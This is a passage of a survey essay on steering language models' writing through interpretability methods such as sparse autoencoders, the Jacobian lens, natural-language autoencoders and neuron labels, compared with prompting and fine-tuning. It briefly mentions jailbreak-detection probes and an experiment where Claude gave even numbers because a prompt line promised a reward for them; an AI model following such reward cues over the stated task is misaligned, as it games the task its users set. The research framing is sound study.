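The objective doesn't account for how a feature affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues therefore wanted to describe both when each feature is active and what happens when its strength changes, and they wanted the two descriptions to agree. In practice, a label usually describes only when the feature is active. To write it, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate the feature most and describes what they have in common.

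To use a feature as a control, researchers can clamp it, which means holding it at a chosen strength s:

h ← h + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ

If the feature has a strength of 2 at some token and s is 10, the program adds 8dᵢ. A simpler option is to add the same multiple of dᵢ at every token, which is ordinary activation steering with a vector from the list.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and found features for famous people, types of computer code and many other things. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recounts that one feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and that strengthening it led the model to write about the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public try this version of the model, called Golden Gate Claude.

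The feature worked as a control for a subject, and its label correctly predicted its effect. But a famous bridge is an easy subject to control and to check, as weddings were in Turner and colleagues' experiments. A few striking examples also couldn't show how often labels predict effects.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a more systematic test of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20 while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Strengths between −5 and 5 barely changed the model's scores on tests of general and medical knowledge. Outside that range the scores fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The researchers were surprised that the same range worked for all 29 features.

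Within the usable range, some features had roughly the effects expected from their labels. Turning up the anti-abortion feature increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

Despite its label, turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 made the model's answers 10% more biased about gender and 13% more biased about age. The feature is active in discussions of gender bias, so turning it up may have made the model bring gender into questions that did not call for it. Anthropic points out that its automatic labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature. They don't indicate whether turning the feature up will increase or reduce bias.

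A feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" worked better. At a strength of 5 it reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, and the model answered as accurately as before. Presenting several sides of a question is partly a way of writing, so this result is encouraging for control over register. However, the tests were multiple-choice, so they measured which answers the model picked and very little about how it writes. The researchers steered the model while it was reading the question, which may have caused some of the side effects.

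Later studies found similar problems. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes labels that identify when a feature is active but not what it causes. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, on 14 steering requests. Steering substantially lowered the model's performance even when it produced the requested behaviour.

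Some of the features that researchers have found with sparse autoencoders are for styles of writing, such as the sarcasm features in OpenAI's study of fine-tuning. Kialy and colleagues found slang features, but had to combine ten of them to get loose control over formality.

### Doubts about the list

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind decided to give sparse autoencoders less priority. They had reasoned that if the technique was finding a model's real concepts, it should already be useful for some practical task. They chose the task of detecting requests for harmful help, some of which contained jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's safety training).

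The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. A probe that could use only one feature from a sparse autoencoder failed even on the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could fit those examples but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

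The team also trained a linear probe on x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did worse on the new examples than a probe on the activations themselves, so the reconstruction had probably lost information about harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe was combining many other concepts, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn. Either could also be true of formality. In both cases, the list would have no single entry for the concept.

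The features did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the harmful-intent experiment was a poor test of sparse autoencoders, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a probe that already has thousands of labelled examples. He expects interpretability to be more useful when nobody has examples that isolate the concept. In one experiment, he and his colleagues wanted a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender. They identified the gender features by hand and removed them, which required no examples that separated gender from profession.

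This reply matters for register because texts that differ only in register are very hard to collect. A researcher could compare contracts with text messages, read the labels of the features that differ, and keep the ones about formality while dropping the ones about money. An average of the activations can't be sorted this way. Marks concedes a weakness in the argument, which is that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

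Smith and colleagues answered that they had based their decision on several failed applications, not just this one. They also thought such a large gap between the two kinds of probe meant the autoencoders had missed the right concepts.

A more direct way to check for missing concepts is to test autoencoders on artificial activations whose features are already known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built such data and counted how many of the features the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of them, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well even when its list of features is mostly wrong. Real models may be easier or harder than the artificial data, but good reconstruction was one of the main reasons for trusting such a list, and this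 result removes it.

Others defend sparse autoencoders. The AxBench benchmark found that simple baselines steered models better, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argued in response that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines. In June 2026 Anthropic described a new variant from its fellowship programme, which averages over whole turns of a conversation. This could make it suitable for controlling register, which lasts much longer than a single token.

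### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a different kind of list in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so every direction has a name from the start. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens.

Suppose one changes the activations h at some middle layer very slightly at position t, and measures how this changes the last layer's vectors at t and at every later position t′. The rates of change form a matrix known as a Jacobian. The researchers average these matrices over many positions in a thousand texts:

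J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

They then use J in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

If J were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on one particular context and leaves a direction's general tendency to make the model produce a certain word, immediately or later. Each row of the matrix UJ is such a direction for one token.

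To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swap two of them. If the activations contain 3v_spider + 0.5v_ant plus other things, the swap changes them to

0.5v_spider + 3v_ant + the same other things

Researchers tested a concept swap on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model normally answers 8, but after the swap it answered 6. On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the right answer for the substituted concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

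One swap changed a line of verse. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap concerned only the rhyme, but the model also changed "coming" to "morning" to suit the new ending. Adjustments like this make it attractive to intervene before the last layer.

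The results for language are less promising for controlling how a model writes. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages, swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", and had it do several tasks.

| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
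| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage switches to French partway through | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed the model's answers to direct questions about a passage's language, but the language of its continuations was largely unaffected. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between plans people can put into words and the unnoticed processing that adjusts their posture.

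Register also seems to be a property that a model can use without representing it by name. The researchers had the model predict the next word of passages where a good prediction depended on a property such as dialect, register or tense. In the examples they describe, the prediction fitted the property, but the property's name appeared in the lens only when they had asked the model to name it. Turning up a direction for "formal" might therefore make a model describe a letter as formal without making the letter any more formal. But a direction can also be derived from examples of text. Srivastav's vectors, which came from the activations on translated sentences, switched the language a model wrote in.

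Another measurement may help explain the difference. The researchers made concept vectors from the model's activations and split each one into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The part in words accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance but produced most of the effect on what the model reported. When they swapped that part, the new concept was among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. If register is mostly in the remainder, the lens would miss it.

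Removing word directions can still affect how a model writes. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position in some of the middle layers, Claude's descriptions of experiences became mechanical and detached, though the quality of its stories fell only slightly. For example, it described someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years as if it were logging events. Other changes of the same size had little effect. The researchers changed the style by removing whichever directions were most active, rather than by choosing a style by name and strengthening it.

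The lens is also limited to concepts with single-token names, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, treats the directions as an approximation, hopefully a useful one, to the space in which the model actually reasons. For now the lens gives fairly good control over a subject the model is reasoning about and over a planned rhyme, but it mainly just describes anything else in the model's writing.

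### Describing activations in sentences

A list of single words can't easily express something like "the polite but impatient tone of a third reminder". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary prose. They train two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation vector h and writes a description z of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads z and produces a vector R(z). Training minimizes the average of

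‖h − R(z)‖²

So the verbalizer earns a good score when its description contains enough information to rebuild the activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. To keep them in plain English, the team first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in their meaning rather than in a hidden code.

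This gives researchers an unusual way to make a steering vector, which is to edit the description. Claude Opus 4.6 normally follows a line about a man who grabbed a carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the man's line, the description of the activations already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and computed

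Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They rescaled Δ and added it to the activations at that one token. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked about half the time, and some results were odd, including one that ended with a mouse and a note in brackets about slightly humorous context.

The edit had put the word "mouse" into the description, so the vector might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment makes this explanation less plausible. Claude had to give an odd number, but a line in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did with random vectors, even though the edited text contained no instruction to choose an odd number.

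The description of the rabbit poem also included its informal, playful register. In principle, one could change this to "formal and solemn" and compute Δ to get a control for that register, then do the same for any other register one can describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not try this, and they say they were not aiming to outperform existing steering methods. The method therefore offers rich descriptions of style, subject and register, and a promising but barely tested way to control them.

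The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a line about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. So the method is probably more reliable for subject and register, which are general properties that last for many tokens. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation vector it describes.

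So far the descriptions have been more useful for finding the cause of a problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Developers could correct the problem by changing the training data, without any steering.

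### The return to neurons

Researchers use both kinds of autoencoder on the assumption that a model's own neurons are too muddled to label. In 2026 several groups challenged this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a computation takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked at transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a whole feed-forward layer, and concluded that many of their features are "neurons in disguise".

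The most detailed evidence comes from Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's remaining, strong activations served a single function. There were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally served a separate function related to tornadoes.

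AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These tests go well beyond reading the examples that activate a neuron most, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown to be misleading. But random text is an easy comparison, and it would be harder to tell a neuron for formal letters from one for business letters.

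Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, wanted people in 2020 to program models through their hidden layers. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) goes further and argues that the usual evidence for superposition was misinterpreted. In 2019 he and Olah had found a neuron for cars in the image model InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network stored "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that could serve as evidence for superposition.

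He also trained improved versions of InceptionV1, changing the design but keeping the same size and training data. In these versions, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When he made the network smaller, its neurons became less specific, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car. Contrary to what the superposition hypothesis would predict, they did not start to combine cars with unrelated things.

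For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts the two sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and he could not yet explain 2 to 4%. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons could be interpreted, even by the most generous measure. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to neurons whose function expands step by step during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

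Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis and stresses that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how far one looks into weak activations. Tigges and colleagues' result suggests that the weak activations matter fairly little, though a 2.9% rise in error is not nothing. Research with small models also suggests that muddled neurons and superposition are separate questions. Bricken and colleagues imagined four equally common situations, each with a different next word, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off:

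| When the neuron is on | What the model has to guess between | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| In situation A | Nothing when on, three words when off | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| In situations A and B | Two words, whether on or off | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The model does better if its neuron responds to two unrelated situations, even though it isn't storing more features than it has neurons. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is therefore not proof of superposition. Finding neurons that each respond to one clear thing also doesn't prove that every concept has its own neuron, because a model could still represent formality through a combination of many neurons that each respond to something narrower.

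Neurons have an advantage as controls if their labels describe their output. Anthropic fellows Shone and Dunlap label a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. Turning up the neuron adds more of the same thing, so such a label is closer to a prediction of the neuron's effect than one based on the texts that activate it, though later layers can still change the result. The labels are also easy to search, because Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring the insides of models, put 8.6 million neurons from nine models online in November 2026.

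There is much less evidence that people can steer current models with such neurons than that they can describe the neurons. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that perform particular reasoning steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steered them to change a model's answers. Suau and colleagues had already used neurons to make GPT-2 write about birds. Both controls affect what a text is about. A control for register would have to keep affecting word choice throughout a letter. The tests by Tigges and colleagues measure how well descriptions predict a neuron's activity, not how increasing that activity changes what the model writes.

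## Does understanding a model give better control than asking or training it?

So far, asking a model for the desired writing has usually worked at least as well as changing its internal representations, and doing both has sometimes worked better than either alone. How much this counts against the hopes of 2021 depends on whether one claims that understanding a model is necessary for controlling it, sufficient, or only helpful.

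The claim that understanding is necessary is the easiest of the three to reject. Developers used instruction tuning to produce models that write letters and summaries on request, without needing to know how the models represent these kinds of text. Judging the other two claims requires experiments that compare methods on the same task.

### One test for all the methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for sparse-autoencoder features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

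For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and Gemma wrote another 72 in its usual way, answering other requests. The steering methods used both sets to find a vector, while the fine-tuning methods trained on the first set. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before each request. Sparse autoencoders needed no examples, since the researchers added the direction of the feature whose label matched the concept.

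Gemma then responded to ten general requests per concept, at 14 different strengths for the steering methods. Half of the requests served to choose the best strength and the other half to measure the result. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for answering the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

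A response marked 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three marks makes the score zero. A model that wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to every question would therefore score zero.

The researchers also tested how well each method detected the concept in new text. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect detection would score 1.

| Method | Steering, 2B (layer 20) | Steering, 9B (layer 20) | Steering, all layers tested | Detection |
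|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (a form of ReFT) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

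Prompting did best overall. In concept-by-concept comparisons, its win rate against sparse autoencoders was 94.5%, counting ties as half a win. Prompting also did much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the difference-between-averages method did much worse than prompting on both. The figures for full fine-tuning are less certain than the others because they cover only 20 concepts on the smaller model.

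The probe results are the strongest evidence against the idea that understanding a model is enough to control it. Probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering towards it. Similarly, when the researchers used their examples to pick the sparse-autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

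AxBench has limits as a test of control over writing. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, so most of the concepts could be identified from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract properties, which they say partly explains the poor result for sparse autoencoders. Making a response include a named concept is also closer to controlling its subject than its register.

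### Later scores on the same benchmark

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the steering score of sparse autoencoders by selecting features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the text that activates them. At layer 31 of the larger model, sparse autoencoders then did better than any other method that works on activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best such method's score.

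In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering with features came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but remained below prompting. The comparison with the original scores is not quite fair, because the tags are simpler concepts, such as "baseball", and the team tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for a product.

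Most of the later progress came from training the intervention. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained vectors on preferences between steered and unsteered responses. The paper favoured these vectors for steering, but vectors trained in the ordinary way, to make the example text more probable, were better at detecting concepts. HyperSteer (2025) trains a second network to produce an intervention from a description of the concept.

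Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by examining what a prompt does to a model's activations. They ran the same response through a model with and without the instruction that had produced it, and subtracted at each token i:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same vector everywhere. So they made the strength depend on the activations:

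h ← h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

Here z is the direction to push in, while w and b determine how hard to push at each token. Training chooses all three at every layer so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. These are the scores at layer 20 or, for methods that act on many layers, on the concepts from layer 20:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
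| One vector trained on preferences | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitating a prompt, same strength at every token | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitating a prompt, strength varies by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

By May 2026, steering had overtaken prompting on this benchmark. On the larger model, the lead was only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 2. On the smaller model, the lead was larger, but the steered responses were noticeably less relevant to the request. Varying the steering strength by token accounts for only part of the improvement, since imitating a prompt at a constant strength already did well.

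This is reasonable evidence that understanding helps, because Heyman and Vandeputte used what they learned about how prompts work inside the model to design a better method. But the method still needs 72 training examples for each concept, the behaviour it imitates comes from prompting, and it does not require anyone to identify what z represents.

### Steering and prompting together

People who can steer a model can usually also prompt it, so the practical question is often whether steering adds anything to a prompt. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested this on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using instructions that a program can check, such as answering in lowercase, in German or in the JSON data format.

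To make a vector, they gave the model many requests with and without the instruction and averaged the difference at the last token of the request. They scaled the result to a length of 1 and called it u. Then they set the strength separately at each token:

c = z̄ − h · u

where z̄ is the average of h · u when the instruction is present. If z̄ is 8 and the current value is 3, the program adds 5u. If the value is already 8, it adds nothing. This avoids pushing a model towards JSON when it is already writing JSON.

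Without any written instruction, steering raised the share of responses in the right format from about 10% to about 30%. Written instructions alone achieved between 60% and 90%, depending on the model, and adding steering vectors noticeably improved on this in two of the four models. The vectors lowered response quality slightly, about as much as written instructions did, though a few responses became repetitive or nonsensical.

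Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the format tests with a version of their own method that acts on a single layer. Here the combination did much better than either part:

| Model | Steering only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 62.8% | 72.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.9% | 66.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.1% | 85.7% | 93.1% |

Coherence fell only slightly for three of the models, but Mistral's score dropped from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. The gain was smallest for Gemma-2-9B, which followed written instructions best to begin with, so steering may add less to a prompt as models get better at following instructions. Format rules are also much simpler than register, though both apply to a whole text.

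### Locating something and changing it

The gap between detecting a concept and steering towards it has a parallel in research on facts. Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts to feed-forward layers in the middle of GPT-2, and ROME edited a fact by changing the weights of one such layer. In 2023 Hase and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where tracing located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. If the tracing explained why the edits worked, the two layers should have been the same.

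The two results are compatible. Tracing measures which activations are enough to restore the right answer after noise has disrupted it, whereas an edit only has to outweigh that answer before the model writes it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what another layer contributed. Meng and colleagues could therefore be right about where GPT-2 normally recalls a fact, even if knowing the location doesn't help someone change the fact.

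Shone and Dunlap address the related objection that facts are spread over too many neurons to understand. They found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts connected with the fact. So we may be able to understand how a model recalls a fact even if the fact has no single location. But this still doesn't show that finding the most important location helps us choose where to edit.

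A direction can also affect what a model reports about itself without affecting what it does in the same way. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used nine methods to make steering vectors for risk-taking in four open models. They applied each vector at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. Largely separate directions controlled the model's answers and its behavior in the task. Asking a model how formal it is could therefore be a misleading test of a formality vector.

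These experiments show that researchers' current partial understanding is often not enough for control, but they don't show that a complete account of a network would be insufficient. Olah's team understood the curve detectors in InceptionV1 well enough to write their weights by hand, which gives nearly complete control over them. No one has nearly as detailed an understanding of how a large language model represents register.

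### One vector, four tasks

A more basic objection is that the directions people use for steering may not represent concepts at all. Under the linear representation hypothesis, adding more of a direction makes its concept stronger, and adding two directions produces text with both concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) describes two experiments in which neither happens.

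In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector and four strengths at which to apply it. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards a different task and not towards the other three. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task. Their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

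A simple example shows how a network can produce the first effect. Let a be the amount of v in the activations, and suppose that a later layer contains two groups of three neurons, whose outputs add up to

A = ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

B = ReLU(a − 4) − 2 ReLU(a − 5) + ReLU(a − 6)

| Amount of v | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

If A makes the text gloomy and B makes it rhyme, then a moderate push along v gives gloomy text and a strong push gives rhyming text that isn't gloomy. The direction works well as a control at either strength, but it has no single meaning. A large model has so many neurons that there are many ways for such arrangements to arise by accident.

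Hewitt's results mean that successful steering is not good evidence that a vector represents the concept it produces. They also mean that a control may behave differently at different strengths. It is less clear how often this matters for vectors made in other ways, because Hewitt trained his to have exactly these effects, and the activations they produce may be unlike any that occur when a model processes ordinary text.

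He anticipates and rejects this objection, arguing that trained vectors steer better than differences between averages, and that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is an odd thing to treat as natural. He says anyone who thinks some vectors are more natural than others should define the difference precisely, which he accepts may be possible. He also accepts that some directions may behave as the hypothesis predicts, but concludes that researchers should not rely on this and should test each intervention thoroughly.

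That advice fits the experience of Stolfo and colleagues. Earlier attempts to combine several vectors into one had mostly failed, so when they wanted a response to be both short and in a given format, they added the two vectors at different layers. Control over both properties improved. A user who wanted writing that was both formal and humorous would also have to test the two vectors together, even if each worked well by itself.

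### Starting again with every new model

In the 2020 discussion, one person made the practical objection that people who set the hidden layers directly would have to repeat the work for every new model, whereas they could reuse a prompt. The same person suggested that researchers might eventually take a concept found in one model and look for the corresponding representation in another.

This has turned out to be possible to a surprising extent. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, tested it on 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. One of their examples is a model that has just read "The capital of Germany is" and would normally continue with "Berlin". They take the activations of a different model at the word "France", convert them with

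h_new = s R h_old

and put the result in place of the first model's activations at "Germany". The model then answers "Paris". R is a rotation, which turns the whole space without stretching it, and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. One can calculate both directly, without gradual training.

The median success rate was 41%. Swapping in the receiving model's own activations for "France" succeeded 55% of the time, so the conversion did not cause most of the failures. More flexible conversions rarely did better. Converting activations from model A to B and then to C caused almost no extra loss, which suggests that the models share much of the structure they use for facts.

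Most studies that transfer steering vectors between models have used closely related models. Stolfo and colleagues took vectors from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and added them to the base versions, which had not learned to follow instructions. For the smaller model, these vectors worked better than vectors made from the base model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares the directions that two models use for the same output tokens, finds a matrix that converts one set into the other, and applies this matrix to a steering vector. Converted vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in the 8-billion-parameter version. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes learning the conversion from the models' activations, so that researchers can find a vector in a small model and use it in a larger one of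 the same family.

Converting a steering vector from one model to another usually loses some control. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), converted vectors scored 5.6 points lower than vectors made in the receiving model on a measure of how faithfully steering produced the intended concept. The loss can be much greater between model families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports strong transfer from one Llama model to another but much weaker transfer from Llama to Qwen.

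The Jacobian lens's word directions might transfer too. In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent compare these directions across open models. On a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, two different models typically scored 0.5 to 0.7 at similar depths, compared with about 0.997 for two measurements of the same model. Elie stresses that he is not an expert and that the agent did nearly all the work, so this is a lead for other researchers.

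Instead of converting an old vector, a researcher who has kept the example texts can run them through the new model and compute a fresh one. Stolfo and colleagues needed only 20 examples to make a vector that gets a model to include a particular word, and Tran and colleagues' vectors for authors were similarly quick to make. The researcher must then find a suitable layer and strength again, but this is far less work than the objection implied. The objection is stronger for sparse autoencoders and labelled neurons, because each new model requires training a new autoencoder or labelling the neurons again.

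Access to the receiving model's activations is a bigger obstacle than reuse across models, because all of these methods require it and users of most commercial models don't have it. The experiments also mainly moved facts, formats and broad behaviours such as toxicity between models, so it is unclear how well a direction for formality would transfer.

### Where understanding helps most

The best case for understanding doesn't depend on beating a prompt on average. It concerns things that are awkward to do with a prompt, such as making a small adjustment. Stolfo and colleagues made a vector for brevity from instructions like "The answer should be brief", and then used it without any instruction about length. These are the lengths of Phi-3's responses to a request for a film plot involving dreams, fist fighting and a superpower:

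| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

Across 50 requests, larger strengths likewise gave shorter responses. Even when the prompt already set a limit of one to five sentences, adding the vector made the model keep to the limit more often in all five cases. People had hoped for this kind of adjustable control, and the vector's effect is much more regular than that of Hewitt's vectors. However, length is an unusually simple property that anyone can check by counting. The ratings for emotion and slang in earlier experiments rose and fell much less evenly.

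Steering may also give better control over properties that are hard to put into words, such as an author's voice, because a vector can be computed from samples without a description. Vectors built from words don't have this advantage. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) used the Jacobian lens to make steering vectors for a small Qwen model from a few words related to each concept. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing in capitals, but were unreliable for complex ones that a few words don't capture. A written instruction would be enough for the simple behaviours. The case for steering is therefore strongest when the vector comes from examples, although fine-tuning can learn from the same examples.

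Understanding has been most clearly useful for predicting what a control will do before using it. To stop a model from using a word, Stolfo and colleagues first made a vector from instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer". They applied the unembedding to the vector, as in the logit lens, and found that it raised the score of the word they wanted to avoid. An instruction to leave out "step" has to mention "step", and the vector reflected that mention. So they made a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which worked. In one example, a model used "step" despite a written instruction not to, and subtracting the vector removed the word.

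The same check can reveal when a control for one property might also change another. The tokens that the vector for writing in Urdu promoted most were "Islam", "Pakistan" and "Pak". Stolfo and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector had captured the right thing. But these tokens also suggest that the vector might change the subject of the text, so someone who wanted a recipe in Urdu would know to check the output for that. Ordinary prompts and fine-tuned models have no equally simple list to inspect.

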